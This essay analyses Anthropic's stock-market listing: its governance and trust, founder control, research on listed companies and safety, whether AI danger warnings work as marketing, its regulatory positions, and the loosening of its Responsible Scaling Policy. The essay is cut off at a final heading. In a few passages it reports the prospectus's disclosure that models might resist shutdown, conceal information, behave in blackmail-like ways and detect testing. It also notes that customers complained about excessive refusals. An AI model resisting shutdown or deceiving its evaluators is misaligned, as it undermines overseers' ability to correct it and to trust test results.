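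If ordinary shareholders wanted Anthropic to release a model quickly and the founders wanted to wait, the founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every ordinary shareholder voted against them. The shareholders could sell their shares, but they couldn't replace a director or accept a takeover bid that the founders opposed.

If the trustees wanted to wait and the founders wanted to release the model, the trustees could replace their three directors with people who agreed with them. They would then need a fourth vote to stop the release or dismiss Amodei. The seventh director might provide it, but if he sided with the founders, the trustees couldn't remove him without the committee's consent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which Nasdaq normally requires to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power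 over the board makes it a "controlled company", a category meant for companies with a dominant owner. The exemption therefore helps the founders limit the trust that is supposed to supervise them.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have special shares that carry votes only on limited matters. They also own ordinary shares, which give them a financial interest in growth that the trustees lack. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the founders' special share lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain.

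This structure protects the founders from investors much better than it protects Anthropic's mission from the founders. If the founders care about safety more than investors do, that is an advantage. Otherwise, the trustees can argue with and embarrass the founders, but might not be able to stop them.

The public benefit duty does little to change this. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that purpose. Before the listing, they would have needed at least 2% of the company's shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price. After the listing, shares worth $2 million were enough, so many more people could sue.

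Most shareholders who sued Anthropic's directors over how they balanced profit and safety would probably lose. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. The duty to balance therefore lets Anthropic put safety first but seldom requires it to. A court would protect a board that delayed a model for six months at great expense, and would usually protect one that released the model after weighing the danger.

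### Is Amodei's promise worth anything?

On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure."

Nothing obliges Anthropic to keep this promise. It contains no test that a model must pass, no deadline and no role for outsiders, and American courts often treat such general assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. It is also in tension with the prospectus. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as an unavoidable part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. Amodei could reply that he meant delaying one unsafe model, which Anthropic can do alone, rather than slowing the field.

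Critics doubted Anthropic's governance long before the listing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one argument that the trust and board are weak and open to investors' influence, and that raising money and keeping up with rivals affect decisions more than formal safeguards do. The special share reduces the concern about investors, who can no longer outvote the founders, but it makes the concern about fundraising and competition more serious, because the founders themselves face both pressures.

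Stronger formal powers might not have helped. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Fried and Reiter on people a company appoints to guard its mission. Their main example is OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out for long. After he returned, the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats, and several safety researchers later left. Fried thinks the attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they dismissed a founder and the staff wanted to follow.

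Amodei's promise is still more credible than it would be from a chief executive whom shareholders could soon dismiss. Investors have also been warned that he may disappoint them. He can resist pressure, but he may not want to, particularly once the larger computing bills arrive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

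### Do listed companies sacrifice safety to please investors?

Many financial executives admit that they would sacrifice long-term value for good quarterly results. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. In the working paper, they also report that 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast.

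The executives were describing their own behaviour, and people don't usually exaggerate their own failings at work. The survey did not cover safety, though. Like the profitable project, a safety delay has costs now and benefits later, but its benefits are harder to see and may go to people outside the company.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American companies that met or only just beat analysts' forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group are more likely to have strained to reach the target. The sample covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to an article by the two researchers reposted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured each year in companies that just met their forecasts,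 compared with one in 27 in the others. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly 417 injuries a year instead of 370.

More workers were injured where these companies had cut optional spending, which can include training and maintenance, and where each employee produced more. The difference was smaller in states where an injury adds more to a company's insurance costs, in highly unionised industries, and in companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. The researchers' explanation, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), is that managers overlook safety when a target is close and an injury seems unlikely, which doesn't require them to decide that an injury is worth it.

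The study does not prove that forecasts cause injuries. A busy quarter could lead to long hours, more accidents and just enough revenue to meet the forecast, even if nobody was trying to please analysts. The study also compares listed companies with one another, so it cannot show how safe they would have been if they had stayed private.

Attention from analysts may make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts might improve safety in general by asking questions, even if their forecasts harm it in quarters when a company is about to miss one.

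Independent private companies also emitted less greenhouse gas than listed ones from 2007 to 2016, and were less likely to incur penalties from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019). The paper allowed for differences in industry, location and many other characteristics. But it found no difference between listed companies and private ones owned by investment firms.

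That second result suggests that having outside investors who want a return may matter more than the listing itself. Anthropic had such investors for years while it was private, so it was never much like an independent family business. If investors also matter more than the listing for safety policies, most of the effect that critics expect from the listing would already have happened.

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) separated the effect of listing from companies' reasons for listing. He studied companies that had filed to go public, some of which later withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls while they are looking for buyers for their shares, and such a fall has little to do with how inventive they would otherwise have been. He could therefore use these market movements to estimate the effect of listing itself.

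The quality of companies' own inventions, which he measured from their patents, declined after they listed. Third Way, an American think tank, puts the decline at 40% over five years. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, although the companies also hired new people and bought inventions from elsewhere. An AI developer that lists could similarly lose experienced safety researchers and replace them with people who care less about its original commitments. But patents are a poor measure of safety work, which often produces nothing a company would want to patent.

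### Does founder control make these findings irrelevant?

Most American listed companies have no shareholder with a majority of the votes, so their managers have more to fear from a bad quarter than Amodei does. This difference weakens the comparison with the survey most, because many of the executives surveyed could have lost their jobs. Founder control would not prevent most of the neglect that Caskey and Ozel describe, because a sales manager with a quarterly target can hurry the safety team without the founders knowing. Founder control also has little effect on the departures that Bernstein found, since employees can sell their shares and leave no matter who controls the company.

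Shareholders sometimes want more caution than managers do. Shive and Forster found that listed companies with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, which suggests that oversight by investors can reduce harm. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority protected Meta from these investors.

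Google is perhaps the closest precedent for Anthropic. Its founders also kept control through special shares when it went public in 2004, and they put the motto "Don't be evil" in the prospectus. By 2012 the company had settled two privacy cases with the Federal Trade Commission, without admitting wrongdoing, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Founder control meant that no outside shareholder could have forced Google to drop the promise, but it also left the founders free to change their minds.

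### What happened to Etsy?

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in April 2015 as a certified B Corp, a label the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Two years later it was losing money and its shares were worth less than at the listing. An investment firm with about 2% of the shares publicly called for lower costs and suggested a sale. In May 2017 Etsy replaced its chief executive and began layoffs that eliminated more than a fifth of its jobs within two months. Later that year it decided to give up the B Corp label, because B Lab would have required it to become a public benefit corporation.

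Etsy had no founder with a majority of the votes and no legal duty to the public, so it lacked both of Anthropic's main protections. It also had ordinary business problems, so its new managers could argue that a failing company would have helped nobody, and sales grew strongly after the changes. The case shows how quickly a small shareholder can influence a struggling company, but not what would happen at a company whose shares investors were eager to buy.

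Veeva Systems, a software developer, listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade are also listed public benefit corporations. All three are much smaller than Anthropic, and their mistakes are unlikely to endanger the public, so their experience is only a rough guide to how a listing would affect Anthropic.

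### Did Anthropic loosen its rules as the listing approached?

Anthropic made several important decisions about safety while it was preparing to list.

| 2026 | Stage of the listing | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Early preparation | Dropped a pledge to pause development in some circumstances | Looser |
| February | Early preparation | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Kept two limits under pressure |
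| June | Eight days after the confidential filing | Began keeping data from business customers that had zero retention | Stricter |
| September | Weeks before the public S-1 | Offered some of those customers zero retention again | Looser |
| September | Weeks before the public S-1 | Agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Stricter |

Anthropic annoyed its business customers in June, when it was about to ask investors to pay for future growth. That would be odd if the listing had simply made the company more commercial. The September concession fits that theory better, but customer complaints and a competing offer from OpenAI explain it just as well. With five decisions and no similar company that stayed private for comparison, timing alone can't show that the listing caused any of them. It is also hard to say when the pressure began, because Anthropic claimed in 2025 that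 it was already operating much like a public company.

Comparing the other developers doesn't show an obvious effect of listing either. xAI was private when Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, and became part of a listed company only when its owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Meta had been listed for more than a decade when it approved romantic chatbot conversations with children. Both companies had a controlling founder who disliked restrictions, which probably explains these decisions better than whether the company was listed.

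OpenAI has taken longer to list than many people expected. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that a listing was not in its near-term plans, but it filed confidentially in June 2026. Axios thought OpenAI would probably publish its S-1 by the time Anthropic priced its shares. OpenAI's listing was still only planned in December 2026, after Anthropic's shares had started trading. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to wait for better results, because it had lost $10.9 billion in a single quarter. The delay could also look like caution, since the company had recently paused training over safety incidents.

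OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that same month to treat revenue as their north star, before the company had any public shareholders. If he did so because of the planned listing, the plan was already affecting OpenAI's priorities. But OpenAI was also losing money and competing with a rival that had just raised over $100 billion, so he might have sent the same memo even if the company had planned to stay private.

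## Are warnings about AI danger a sales strategy?

Critics who call AI companies' warnings a sales strategy may mean that talk of danger makes the product sound powerful, that a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff, or that the regulation the companies ask for would hurt smaller rivals. Each claim needs its own evidence. All three have some support, and the reputation claim has the most, but none explains very well why Anthropic kept giving warnings after earlier ones had angered the US government.

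### Does talk of danger make a product sound powerful?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its technology but predicts terrible results instead of wonderful ones. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's essay, which complains of critical writing that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype". Vinsel was thinking mostly of outside critics, who accidentally give a company free publicity. A Vice podcast applied the idea to predictions of AI doom, with the joke that such stories are "what people tell you when they're selling something".

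If companies' warnings are meant as advertising, they should mostly be about abilities that customers would pay for. Anthropic's warnings about hacking fit this. In April 2026, two months before it released Fable, the company said its model Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public. A bank that hears a model can break into computers may well want to try it on its own systems. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, has some sympathy for people who call such announcements "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing". But in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* he also called Fable very impressive and accepted that the cautious release could have been justified.

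Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now, including through ordinary errors. A company that wanted to sell AI would focus on the same dangers, because a model that could cause a catastrophe looks more powerful than one that makes errors, but a company that was really afraid of catastrophes would do so too.

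Warnings that a company might lose control of its models are harder to explain as advertising, since few businesses would pay more for a model because of that risk. Anthropic told investors that its models might "resist shutdown", conceal information and behave in ways resembling blackmail. It also said that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which makes their safety hard to assess. Margaret O'Mara, a technology historian, told Reuters that AI companies are unusual in calling their own product dangerous, whereas companies that listed in the dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth" (The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*).

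A prospectus is a good place to check whether a company uses danger as advertising, because the company writes it for investors. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft, compared with about 38 of 277 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Yet Mowshowitz, who closely read the version that Anthropic made public in October, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" and mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly. Lawyers could easily have added the extra pages because of Anthropic's many disputes with the government. If Anthropic had thought that warnings of danger would sell shares, it would probably have made them more vivid.

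Investors' reactions don't settle the question. On 12 September 2026, with Anthropic's listing approaching, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the underwriters might lower the company's valuation or postpone the sale. At least some people therefore thought the warning might hurt the share sale rather than promote it. Brad Gerstner, one of Anthropic's investors, replied that "the market knows how to price risk", but his firm already owned part of the company, so he had a financial reason to sound confident.

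### Does a reputation for caution attract customers and staff?

Thompson's own theory is that Anthropic's concern for safety gives it "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". Researchers who join can build the most powerful technology in the world and still think of themselves as the people who take its dangers seriously. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-interested decisions as good for its users, and has often been right.

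If he is correct, Anthropic should find it easier than its rivals to hire and keep researchers. Thompson says OpenAI lost "huge amounts of talent" to Anthropic, but he gives no figures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some may have moved for money rather than safety, since shares in a smaller, faster-growing company can make an engineer rich. There is better evidence that safety motivated Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, before Claude existed. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they said they left to build a company that put safety first.

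Employees who join a company because of its safety commitments may leave because of them. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". The State of AI reports that another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a public warning that he insisted was "not a marketing stunt". A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and probably some shares, so he loses much more by giving such a warning than his employer does by publishing an essay.

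The benefit of such warnings is less clear with customers. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 told viewers that Claude carried no advertisements, not that AI was dangerous or Claude especially safe. Business customers value reliability, but they complained about how often Mythos and Fable refused their requests, and Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards by September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers may like buying from a company with a cautious reputation and still dislike the caution when it interrupts their work.

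Khlaaf thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and began to drop it in 2026, when it no longer served the company's interest. That could explain why Anthropic weakened its safety framework in February, but not why Amodei published his call for a slowdown seven months later, when he needed to impress investors.

### Would regulation hurt smaller rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that on 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy"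 of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. He is a venture capitalist, so he had his own reasons to prefer light rules for start-ups.

Regulation can favour large companies. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on tests and reports. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. So if the capture claim is right, a large developer will support laws with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small companies.

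Anthropic did not do this with SB 53, a 2025 California law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (404 Media). Clark cited such thresholds in his reply to Sacks (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic also sells Claude to thousands of start-ups, so it would lose customers if regulation ruined them. Amodei, too, rejected Sacks's accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

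More plausibly, Anthropic wants rules for rivals of its own size. It had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 added little to its costs and prevented other large developers from saving money by not having one. But a company that believed in safety frameworks would also want its competitors to have them, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with either a profit motive or a safety motive.

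Critics can find better evidence in the bills that Anthropic was less keen on. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over serious harm. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic opposed this bill but endorsed the much weaker SB 53. That is slightly unfair. Anthropic objected to the first version of SB 1047, partly because the state could have acted before any harm occurred. After legislators changed the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Still, a company that prefers rules it can easily meet would have taken the same positions.

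Lansing also describes a federal bill that Anthropic was quietly promoting in October 2026. It would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill more than 50 people. She finds that threshold shocking, and the bill would probably stop very few releases. The bill might also protect Anthropic, because in June the government had restricted two of its models without meeting such a test. But few companies ask for a law that would let the government ban their main product.

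Michael Hiltzik, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, thinks the large AI companies have proposed what amounts to self-regulation. Sacks also accuses the industry of writing rules for its own benefit, but he says those rules crush start-ups, which they couldn't do if they hardly restricted anyone.

Amodei's proposal for an industry-wide slowdown could be profitable too. Developers spend billions on training partly because they are afraid of falling behind. If they all agreed to train new models less often, they would save money, and whoever was ahead might stay ahead. American law restricts such agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked for a legal waiver. He may be sincere, but a regulator would be right to check whether the agreement reduced danger or only limited competition.

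### Did the companies take the same positions?

The companies did not support the same laws, which suggests that warnings and calls for regulation did not serve a commercial interest that all developers shared.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Federal ban on state AI laws (failed in 2025) | SB 53 (California, passed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Lobbied against it | Endorsed it |
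| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted one national framework | Said it could "live with it" |
| Google | Opposed | Lobbied for it, according to press reports | Did not publicly support it |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for it, according to press reports | Did not publicly support it |

Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI later had some of the loosest chatbot rules in the industry. When the European Union published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI in July 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign it and Meta refused. A company's position on one law is therefore not a very good guide to its position on another, or to how carefully it runs its own products.

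The companies are similarly divided in their political spending. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI told its staff that it would make no such donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. But *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several of its largest investors gave more than $100 million in total to Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI and prefers a national framework. That figure may include pledges, since *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum) reports that the group had $70 million on hand and tens of millions more committed. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group that supports President Trump. Meta set up its own political groups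 for state elections, reportedly with tens of millions of dollars, while Google relied more on lobbyists and trade associations.

Most reports assumed that Anthropic's $20 million donation would help elect candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred the group receiving the money from using it in federal elections, and had not corrected the press. The mistake probably helped the group look like a serious opponent to Leading the Future. It also made Anthropic appear to be taking a larger political risk than it was.

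The companies' different businesses explain part of this pattern. Meta has released models that anyone can download and modify, so a law that makes developers responsible for later misuse is a bigger threat to Meta than to Anthropic. Meta, Google and OpenAI also serve huge numbers of consumers, including children, and must comply with state laws on privacy, advertising and child safety, so they had more to gain from a federal ban on state rules.

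Business models explain Anthropic's actions less well. A company that sells mostly to businesses might not have cared much about the federal ban on state AI laws, but Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials complained about this and about the company's hiring of former Biden administration staff. A large developer usually prefers one national rule to fifty different ones and would rather not anger officials. Anthropic may have hoped that state laws would eventually force Congress to pass a national one, but it accepted political harm that its rivals avoided.

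### How expensive is it to warn people?

A costly signal is an action that supports a claim because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by taking that action. An essay about the end of the world is easy to write, so its value as evidence of the author's sincerity depends on how customers, investors and governments respond, and on whether the author could have foreseen their response.

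Suppose a developer's warnings earn it $300 million a year through higher sales and easier recruitment. A company that cares only about profit will give them if the government is friendly and they cost $50 million a year, but will stop if a hostile government raises the cost to $600 million, because it would then lose $300 million a year. A developer that continues must think the warnings are worth at least $300 million a year for other reasons, or expect a larger commercial benefit later.

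Asking for AI regulation did become politically harder after 2023. That year, when the government was worried about AI and such requests helped a developer's reputation, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. In May 2025, under an administration that wanted faster development, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind because of competition from China, but his position moved in the direction that had become politically easier, while Anthropic's did not.

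Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its positions on regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The company added that the rules it advocated could slow its growth, and that regulators had used its disclosures to make stricter demands on it than on less open competitors. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior".

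Unlike many risks in a prospectus, this one had already materialised. Besides the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers until the department relented. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for its listing. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the main danger was that commercial customers would lose confidence.

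Cynics can also point to the June episode. The government apparently believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Thompson raises the question of why a company that calls its models dangerous would fight a government that treats them as dangerous. Anthropic's position was consistent if it thought that the models were risky but this flaw was not. Even so, it argued that the danger was smaller when a larger danger would have cost it money.

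Some warnings require little sacrifice from the company that makes them. In September 2026 Altman said that safety concerns made it "ill-advised" for an AI company to go public at that moment, and that OpenAI would no longer list that year. OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year, so it gave up almost nothing by waiting. The remark also embarrassed Anthropic, which was about to list.

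Other warnings came before there was a chatbot to sell. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, several months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei was the lead author of a 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, five years before he started Anthropic. Early warnings can still help someone attract donors and colleagues, and a person may keep repeating an old belief after it becomes useful. These warnings are therefore better evidence of where the belief came from than of why a company promotes it now.

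Anthropic could also be continuing its warnings because, after years of them, suddenly stopping could drive away staff and customers who had believed them. Continuing might also help it politically later. Engadget expected the November elections to bring in a Congress more hostile to AI companies, with some candidates calling for a pause in training. A developer that had supported regulation might find such a Congress easier to deal with, although Engadget thought Anthropic's political problems would get worse.

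### Can a profitable belief be sincere?

Anthropic may sincerely believe its warnings about AI even though it told investors that the market would reward trustworthy AI, just as a doctor who is paid to treat patients may still want them to recover. Critics can treat the remark as an admission, but profit would justify inferring insincerity only if people who did not hold the belief were much more likely to profit from it than people who did.

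Investors' choices can make founders' sincere beliefs look like a sales strategy. Suppose 100 people who are sincerely worried about AI want to start companies, and 20 of them have worries that would help to sell a product. If investors fund 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the funded founders will have commercially useful beliefs, even though none of them is lying. Most of the people whose beliefs would drive customers away will not get funded, so the public will not hear of them.

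Thompson thinks Anthropic's justifications work because the company believes them. This worries him more than cynicism would, because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost any decision that gives them more power. He suspected, for example, that Anthropic would eventually find a safety reason to train its models on the business data it had begun to keep, if not too many customers left. Customers objected, and within three months the company was designing a system that would let it avoid holding the data at all, so his prediction has not had a fair test.

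He jokes that every policy turns out to be great for business, "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". That claim is easier to check. The retention rule annoyed customers and the lobbying annoyed the government, so the policies are not all as good for business as he suggests.

Better evidence of insincerity would be a difference between what a company says in public and what its staff say in private. Cigarette companies knew their product was more harmful than they admitted. An AI company that used fear as advertising would do the opposite, with its leaders calling their models harmless in internal messages while warning everyone else about them. No such messages from Anthropic have become public. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, has instead put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a blunter warning than anything Anthropic's lawyers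 wrote for investors.

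## Do companies give up revenue for safety, or loosen commitments to compete?

AI companies have done both since 2025. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled firms and kept a powerful model off the general market for about four months, but it also dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards, and later scrapped a model that did badly in the company's own tests. Both companies justify their looser commitments by what rivals might do, and there is no sign that customers asked for them. Their restraint is harder to interpret, because most of it also reduced legal risk or withheld only an upgrade to a product already on sale.

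### How does pressure from rivals differ from pressure from customers?

A customer who objects to a safety rule makes it more expensive to keep but doesn't change how much harm it prevents. A rival can make the rule both more expensive and less useful. Suppose the first public model that can help attackers break into hospitals leads to 100 attacks a year, and each similar model adds only 5 because most attackers already have what they need. If three developers have released such models, a fourth would prevent only 5 attacks a year by holding back its own. It might also lose $1 billion in sales, part of which it would have spent on safety research, so even a company that cared only about preventing harm could decide to release its model.

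But all four developers can reason this way, and if all four had held back, they would have prevented 115 attacks. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to sell the model. A developer that expects its rivals to release has a reason to loosen its rules early, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

If a company loosens a rule because of its rivals, it should be willing to restore the rule once they adopt it too, and it should stay strict about dangers that no rival's model yet poses. A company responding to customers will relax whichever rules they complain about, as Anthropic did with data retention. These predictions don't fully separate safety motives from commercial ones, because a developer that falls behind its rivals also loses sales.

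### What did Anthropic promise before and after February 2026?

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards at each danger threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. An October 2024 revision kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

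Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made any promise to delay depend on competitors.

| If Anthropic's safeguards are not adequate and... | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| competitors are close behind with weak safeguards | Pause, with a possible exception | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
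| all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |

In a footnote added to its old policy in 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and was already creating a serious risk. Anthropic now says the old policy applied regardless of what other developers did, which is slightly too simple. Still, the old policy required the company to justify an exception, whereas the new one requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

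The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

### Why did Anthropic drop the promise?

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had become less interested in regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition"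 in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic did not mention a customer request in any of these explanations.

Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it had met the existing requirements "at reasonable costs". So it kept the promise while that was fairly cheap and dropped it before it could become expensive. A profit-seeking firm would do the same, but so might a safety-minded one that had concluded it could not meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

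Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that cared mainly about its image would probably have preferred the loose definitions, because openly changing the policy damaged Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped trusting any developer's promises. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make.

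Critics also doubted that risk reports could replace a promise to pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI systems that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October, Mowshowitz described METR as questioning Anthropic's methods while agreeing that the risk was low.

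The change could matter soon, because the old promise might have begun to restrict Anthropic within a few years of being written. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a model that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. The two measures use different baselines, so the estimate doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold.

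### Did later revisions restore the promise?

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.1, it said that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and that it always had been. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These changes gave outsiders and the trust a little more influence, but none restored an obligation to pause.

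The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards in October, almost three months before its deadline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Better testing also helps Anthropic sell its models, so meeting the first goal is weak evidence that it would meet a goal that drove customers away.

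Anthropic also wrote a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that it has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, whereas a developer that breaks a voluntary policy mostly risks embarrassment. Legal caution is therefore a good explanation for why Anthropic wrote a less demanding document for the state, whatever it thinks about safety.

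### When may OpenAI lower its safeguards?

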